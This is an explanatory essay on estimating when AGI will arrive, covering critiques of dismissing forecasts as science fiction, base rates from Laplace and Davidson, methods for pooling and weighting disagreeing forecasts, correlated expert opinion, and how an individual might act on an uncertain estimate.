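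When Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later at the end of 2025, Marcus took it as vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's median at the time was December 2030, which left a substantial chance of AGI before that term ends in January 2029. Within a year, the group had moved its dates earlier again in response to new evidence. Marcus may turn out to be right, but the later median was weak evidence for ruling out AGI by then.

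### Was it fantasy to expect AI mathematicians?

Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy". In an episode of the podcast Moonshots released on 17 July 2025, Schmidt said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two. He reasoned that mathematics and programming use simpler languages than ordinary speech, and that AI can practise them endlessly without data from the physical world.

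One year and two days later, an Anthropic employee announced that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result had been verified by the next morning. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem followed in September, and Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

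Schmidt never defined "world-class", so a strict grader could say that he was slightly late, or that a mathematician must also choose which problems are worth solving. But his forecast was far closer than the surveyed researchers' median of about 2054 for a Millennium-class problem, so "pure fantasy" was a bad description of it.

Marcus (2026) has since made a more careful objection in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He wrote that OpenAI's new system could be a legitimate step towards AGI, or could just exploit software's ability to check proofs. OpenAI had revealed too little about its method for outsiders to tell. The second possibility fits Schmidt's own explanation of why mathematics would come early. Schmidt also expects specialised AI "savants in every field within five years" (Fortune, 2025), but many fields have no equivalent of a proof checker, so success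 in mathematics is only modest evidence for his broader forecast.

Marcus has also invoked science fiction to dismiss a forecast by Musk. Musk had already wrongly forecast AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) replies that here in 2026, "as opposed to scifi dreamland", people can still do many things that machines can't. He says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each prediction and got no reply. The offers are more informative than the insult because Marcus would lose money if he was wrong.

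### How much should the resemblance count?

A likelihood ratio can show how much the complaint "that is science fiction" proves. Imagine 100 bold forecasts about technology, of which 20 will come true. Suppose that 60% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones resemble science fiction:

| | Resemble fiction | Don't resemble it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come true | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Turn out false | 64 | 16 | 80 |
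| Share that come true | 16% | 33% | 20% |

A reader who gave one of these forecasts a 20% chance and then noticed that it sounded like a film should lower that to about 16% (12 ÷ 76). The resemblance makes little difference because the likelihood ratio, 0.75 (0.6 ÷ 0.8), is close to 1.

Dismissing the forecast would require a much lower ratio. Its probability would fall from 20% to 1% only if true forecasts resembled fiction about a twenty-fifth as often as false ones. If 80% of false forecasts resembled fiction, only about 3% of true ones could resemble it. The real percentages are unknown, but 3% is hard to believe, because novelists wrote about submarines, Moon landings and video calls before engineers built practical ones. An accurate forecast of any of them would once have sounded like science fiction.

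Even the drop to 16% may be too large. Many people start with a low estimate because a forecast sounds outlandish. If they lower that estimate again because the forecast sounds like a film, they count the same impression twice.

The complaint that a forecast resembles science fiction deserves more weight when it identifies a fault the two share. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock, who compares some warnings about AI to fan fiction because they treat politicians as game pieces that respond sensibly to good arguments. Real politicians act on impulse, out of grudges and in bad faith. Mock has a point about *AI 2027*, in which the leading company stays on good terms with the US government, unlike Anthropic in early 2026. The criticism is a reason to trust the scenario's politics less, but it gives no new reason to doubt the scenario's estimates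 of how fast AI will improve.

### How fiction shapes expectations

Fiction can affect forecasts even if nobody cites it. For their 2019 paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope that machines will free them from work but fear that machines will make them useless.

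With Kate Coughlan, they tested these ideas on a representative sample of the British public in *Scary Robots* (2019). A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The public evidently knows the ideas that fill novels and films, but the survey can't show that people learned them from fiction, because newspapers and technology companies repeat the same ideas.

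The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reached a similar view in its 2018 report *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*. It warned that popular stories exaggerate both the hopes and the fears, and focus too much on humanoid robots. It also thought stories could influence researchers and the direction of their work. The report drew mainly on workshops and historical examples, so it can't show how much fiction has shifted the dates researchers forecast.

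Science fiction could make people's forecasts earlier or later. Films in which AI wakes up and takes over within days may make a sudden intelligence explosion easier to imagine. But someone who pictures AI as a walking, talking robot may underestimate progress in software because they still don't see such robots in people's homes.

Scenarios can have the same effect on governments. Marcus believes that *AI 2027* influenced thinking in Washington. He notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it and that officials' arguments resemble the scenario's. The officials may have picked up those arguments elsewhere, since AI companies had been making similar ones for years.

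Forecasters and storytellers also borrow from each other, which makes it easy to count one idea several times. Minsky and Good both advised on the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke co-wrote. Both had recently predicted that human-level AI, or better, would probably arrive by about the end of the century. The film's intelligent computer, HAL, is running a spaceship by 2001. A viewer who took the film as support for the two scientists' predictions would partly have been counting those predictions twice. Vinge later quoted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in his 1993 essay, and Kurzweil helped make the idea famous.

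Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that an expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Endorsements from two experts who reached their views independently should raise her estimate to 90%. If the second expert copied the first, her estimate should rise only to 75%. If both took the claim from the same novel and never checked it, her estimate should stay at 50%.

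Most AI forecasters fall between these cases. Many grew up with the same books and films, which may explain why they worry about similar events, but they have since looked at test scores, revenue and the speed of AI research. Schmidt calls the expectation of superintelligence within a few years the "San Francisco consensus", because most people who hold it work there. He thinks it will take one and a half to two times as long as they expect. Agreement within such a group is most informative when its members can cite different measurements.

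## Combining the sources into your own estimate

A reader without training in AI can't check most timelines herself, but she can judge the people who publish them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use. Here is how they apply to AI timelines:

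| Goldman's evidence | Where to find it for AI | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and their replies to each other | Public debates, such as titotal's exchange with Lifland and Kokotajlo | Fairly |
| Agreement from other experts | Surveys, panels and joint statements | Weak, unless the experts reached their views separately |
| Other experts' ratings, including qualifications | Degrees, prizes and jobs at AI companies | Weak, because nobody awards a qualification in dating AGI |
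| Interests and biases | Shareholdings, funding and reputations | Fairly; easy to find but hard to turn into a number |
| Track record | Scored forecasts since 2016 | Strong for the next year or two, weak for AGI |

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see the answer. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that he has expertise, even if she never learns how he makes them. She can check one-year forecasts about AI in the same way. She can't check forecasts of AGI this way until it arrives, and accuracy about the near term has so far been a poor guide to who is right about the long term.

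A forecaster's track record is a better guide to accuracy than their written arguments. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared ways of picking the best 10 or 20 of 30 forecasts on each question in a set of forecasting tournaments. Picking by the forecasters' past accuracy worked best. Picking by the quality of their written reasoning came second but was still useful.

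A novice can learn something from a debate she only half understands. Goldman argues that if one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns against relying on speed and polish, which skilled debaters can fake. Someone who can't read code could still see that Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew a graph and an argument after titotal's criticism. That is a reason to rely less on their model, though it also suggests that they correct mistakes.

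A source's interests can strongly affect its conclusions. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But AI companies sometimes have reasons to play down their progress as well as reasons to exaggerate it, so a reader can't correct for their interests just by adding a few years to their forecast dates.

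### A starting point from history

To combine sources, a reader needs to choose one event and one date. The example here is AGI by 31 December 2029, using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost.

Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past successes to count, but Laplace's rule of succession still gives a probability. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far.

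AI research began as a field in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance that it arrives in 2027. Each further year without AGI lowers the chance, to 1 in 73 for 2028 and 1 in 74 for 2029. The chance of no AGI in all three years is 96% (71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74), so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2029 is 4%.

The rule has serious flaws, which Tom Davidson set out for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting each month, rather than each year, as an attempt raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

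Davidson's repair is to replace the 50% with a more sensible chance of success in the first year. He looked at how long comparable efforts have taken, including ambitious technologies that whole scientific fields set out to build, and at how often inventions have transformed work. He thought these comparisons were weak evidence, but they led him to favour a figure of about 1 in 300. The lower the starting figure, the less difference 70 years of failure makes to it:

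| Chance of success in the first year | Chance for 2027, after 70 failures | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 4.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.3% |

These figures give 1957, when a handful of researchers shared a few slow computers, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore made other versions that count researchers' years of work or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the effort in the near future will be large compared with all the effort so far. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. If the same two- to fourfold increase applies to the next three years, 0.8% becomes about 2–3%.

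That is close to Laplace's 4%, but only because two errors in Laplace's version roughly cancel out. It starts with far too high a chance of success, and it ignores the growth in effort. The rest of this example uses 3%.

Neither version accounts for what AI can do. Davidson left this out on purpose. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. She wouldn't know that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, or that it still can't reliably organise a party. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but today it probably makes them too low.

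### Pooling forecasts that disagree

The next step is to consult people who have looked at the technology. No group has published a probability for exactly this event and date, so these figures are rough guesses at what their published views imply:

- 50% for company insiders, whose leaders said in early 2025 that AGI was about five years away
- 20% for surveyed AI researchers, whose median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people is 2042
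- 5% for superforecasters, whose median date for AGI is 2047 if it arrives before 2100

All three should include the chance that somebody deliberately slows development, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown needs lowering first.

The plain average of 50%, 20% and 5% is 25%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds here are 1, 0.25 and 0.053. Multiplying them gives 0.013, and the cube root of that is 0.236. Converting back to a probability gives 19% (0.236 ÷ 1.236).

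The two methods differ most when a forecast is extreme. If the superforecasters said 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall only from 25% to 23%, but the geometric mean would fall from 19% to 6%. The larger drop is an improvement if they have excellent evidence, but a serious mistake if they didn't carefully distinguish "very unlikely" from "one in a thousand".

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a short proof that the plain average's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores. If AGI arrives by the end of 2029, the average forecast of 25% will score 0.56, while the three groups' scores will average 0.60. If it doesn't, the figures will be 0.06 and 0.10. So a reader who averages will do at least as well as she would expect from picking a group at random. One of the groups will do better than the average,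 but she doesn't know which.

In practice, the geometric mean of the odds has usually done slightly better than the plain average. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the plain average and the median, and moving the result further from 50% improved it again. On 847 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the plain average.

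Some of the largest reported gains come from methods that nobody can use for AGI, because they need many similar questions with known answers. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, improved on the plain average's Brier score by 26.7%. They corrected people's forecasts for over- or underconfidence, then averaged the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines forecasts by AI models, using weights learned from how the models did on earlier questions.

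There is also a good case for the plain average. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to have the right figure. Her own probability should then be 5.5%, which is the plain average. The geometric mean would give her 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for cases like this. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* prefers the geometric mean in general, but recommends the plain average for models whose assumptions can't all be true.

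AI timelines are partly like that, because many forecasters who give early dates assume AI will soon greatly speed up its own development, while many who give late dates assume it won't. Both methods are therefore defensible, and the gap between 19% and 25% is small compared with the uncertainty in the three forecasts.

*My current best guess* also concludes that the weights usually matter more than the formula. On those Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the geometric mean's score from 0.130 to 0.116, a bigger gain than replacing the plain average with the geometric mean.

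### Ten forecasters who are worth one and a half

An average can also be too cautious. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that when forecasters share background information, averaging counts that information once per forecaster and pulls the result too far towards it.

Suppose two people start from the 3% base rate, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 20%. The average of their forecasts is 20%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should give a much higher estimate. Each piece multiplies the odds by about eight, so if they are independent, together they raise 3% to 67%. If both people had found the same piece of evidence, 20% would be right.

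Forecasts of AGI are much closer to the second case, because forecasters look at the same models and benchmarks and read each other's work. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler worked out how much this kind of overlap matters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors that all correlate with each other at *r*, they are worth this many independent forecasters:

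*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A correlation of 0 between forecasters' errors means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the forecasters always make the same error. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones (10 ÷ 6.4 = 1.56), and a thousand provide only as much as 1.7.

A correlation of 0.6 isn't unusually high for experts' judgements. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many pages it sold each year. Their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

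These figures somewhat overstate the problem because they measure how closely experts' answers agree, and accurate experts will also agree. Clemen and Winkler's formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, which nobody can measure for AGI dates yet, so 0.6 is only a plausible guess.

Discussion can make forecasts more alike without making them more accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people who could see each other's predictions made more similar ones, and the crowd sometimes performed worse. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the spread of superforecasters' answers to the 2022 tournament's question about Bostrom and AGI shrank by 42% as they debated it. They may have shared good evidence or just drifted towards each other's answers.

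Goldman argues that a second opinion adds evidence only if the person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a novice learns nothing new from a follower's agreement, because the follower would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. Goldman proves that this holds even for a follower who copies the guru only 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to copy a false belief as a true one.

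Many commentators moved their forecasts of transformative AI earlier after reading METR's report on Anthropic. Most of them couldn't see the redacted evidence, so they would have done the same if METR had made a mistake. Their revised forecasts and METR's report therefore count as one source. Someone who tested the report's conclusion against separate data, and would have reported a failure, deserves some separate weight.

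Suppose a reader has collected ten forecasts for AGI by the end of 2029. Eight people say 50%, all because of METR's report, one says 20% and one says 5%. Her answer depends heavily on how she counts the eight:

| The eight count as | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight forecasters | 43% | 39% |
| One and a half (errors correlated at 0.6) | 29% | 23% |
| One forecaster | 25% | 19% |

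### How much weight each group deserves

So far, each group has had an equal say. Here are the results with other weights:

| Insiders (50%) | Surveys (20%) | Superforecasters (5%) | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 25% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 17% | 11% |
| None | Half | Half | 13% | 10% |

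Judged on their recent forecasts, insiders have the best claim to extra weight, since company leaders were mostly off by only months in Todd's comparison. But optimists are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies' leaders define AGI vaguely, which are both reasons to trust insiders less.

Superforecasters have the best record on general questions, but a poor one on AI. Some of their longer-range answers were also incoherent. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, they gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but 3% by 2100. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin (16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100).

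The surveys include the most people and are least skewed by a few outspoken ones, but their newest answers date from December 2024. If recent forecasts deserve more weight, the surveys should get less than a third of the total.

None of these points is strong enough to justify ignoring a group or relying on one alone. Reasonable weights give a range of roughly 10% to 35%, with about 20% as a sensible middle. This range reflects only disagreement about weights and formulas, and the three forecasts could also be wrong. For example, if a better reading of the insiders' views were 30% instead of 50%, the equally weighted average would fall from 25% to 18%.

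A reader can check her estimate against the 3% base rate. To get from 3% to 20%, she has to believe that what has happened in AI is about eight times as probable if AGI will arrive by the end of 2029 as it is if AGI won't. Getting to 10% takes a ratio of just under four, and getting to 35% takes about 17. Rapid progress in mathematics and METR's findings support a higher ratio, while AI's trouble with real office tasks supports a lower one. If eight seems too high, her estimate should be below 20%. She shouldn't average in the 3% as a fourth forecast, because the other forecasters already know that 70 years have passed without AGI.

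### Acting without knowing the date

A range of 10% to 35% sounds too vague to use, but many decisions come out the same way anywhere within it. Suppose an accountant is considering three ways to prepare for AGI by the end of 2029. Preparing is worthwhile if its cost is less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. With invented figures:

| Choice | Cost | Loss it prevents if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 | Worth it if the chance is above |
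|---|---|---|---|
| Keep more money in easily accessible savings | $500 in lost interest | $10,000 | 5% |
| Take an evening course in a second skill | $4,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Leave accounting and retrain full-time | $60,000 | $80,000 | 75% |

She should build up her savings and stay in her job whether the true figure is 10% or 35%. Only her decision about the course depends on where her estimate falls in that range. She could take the first module and decide about the rest later, or look for a course that would help her career even without AGI.

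Being wrong in one direction can do much more harm than being wrong in the other. If she takes the course and AGI doesn't come, she has lost $4,000 and some evenings. If she stops paying into her pension because she expects AGI to make money worthless, and AGI doesn't come, she could be poor in old age. To justify stopping, she would need to be nearly certain of both AGI's arrival and its effect on the economy.

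Some choices make sense on any timeline because today's AI already justifies them. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that even if AI stopped improving now, organisations and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb existing systems. A firm that learns to check AI's work, or a government that hires people who can test AI systems, will probably benefit whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2060.

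The accountant should also decide in advance what would change her mind, which makes it harder to explain away unwelcome news later. For each observation, she writes down how likely she thinks it is if AGI will arrive by the end of 2029, and how likely if it won't. Starting from 20%, her list might look like this:

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance of seeing it if AGI is coming by the end of 2029 | Chance if it isn't | New estimate if she sees it | New estimate if she doesn't |
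|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators find that AI has greatly sped up research at a second leading company | 60% | 25% | 38% | 12% |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on real office tasks that take people four hours | 50% | 20% | 38% | 14% |
| AI organises a child's birthday party from start to finish in most of 20 trials | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |

To get the first new estimate, she multiplies her odds of 0.25 by 2.4 (60 ÷ 25), which gives odds of 0.6, or a probability of 38%. The "doesn't" column applies only if somebody has looked. If no investigators visit a second company, she learns very little about how fast its research is going.

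She also shouldn't apply all three changes in full. One much better model could produce every result on the list, so each observation makes the others less surprising. Her probabilities are guesses too, but if she writes them down, she can notice if she later gives a minor product launch more weight than a result she had chosen as a test.

### Common mistakes

Averaging several sources keeps your estimate steadier than adopting the latest headline, as many people do. In April 2026, Observer reported that the *AI 2027* group had moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. By November the group was predicting that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. A reader who took her date from each story would have moved it by several years and back again in seven months. If she had instead treated the group as one of three equally weighted sources, and its probability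 had risen from 35% to 50% while the others stayed the same, her average would have risen by five percentage points.

Those two headlines were about different events. Observer's range also looks like a mix-up, because it matches the group's January dates for an Automated Coder rather than its later ones for AGI.

Averaging forecast dates makes sense only if they are for the same milestone. Lee compares three forecasts: Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027", Kokotajlo's 2028 for an Automated Coder and the expert panel's 2050 for AGI. Their average is 2035, which isn't an estimate of when any of these milestones will be reached. It is better to convert each forecast into a probability of the same event by the same date, and to leave out any that are too vague to convert.

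Forecasts for milestones that sound alike can be decades apart. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", which meant a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. In Hadshar's account of the follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as much as that would. Quoting 2060 as their forecast for AI taking every job would badly misrepresent them.

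Expert disagreement is not a good reason to ignore the subject, because a range of forecasts from 5% to 50% is not evidence for 0%. The long wait for AGI doesn't justify a forecast near 0% either. Davidson found that, in his framework, a chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% would have to come mainly from believing, before anyone had tried to build it, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Someone who says that nobody knows, but makes plans that would fail if AGI arrived by 2029, is relying on a more confident forecast than any of the three in this example.
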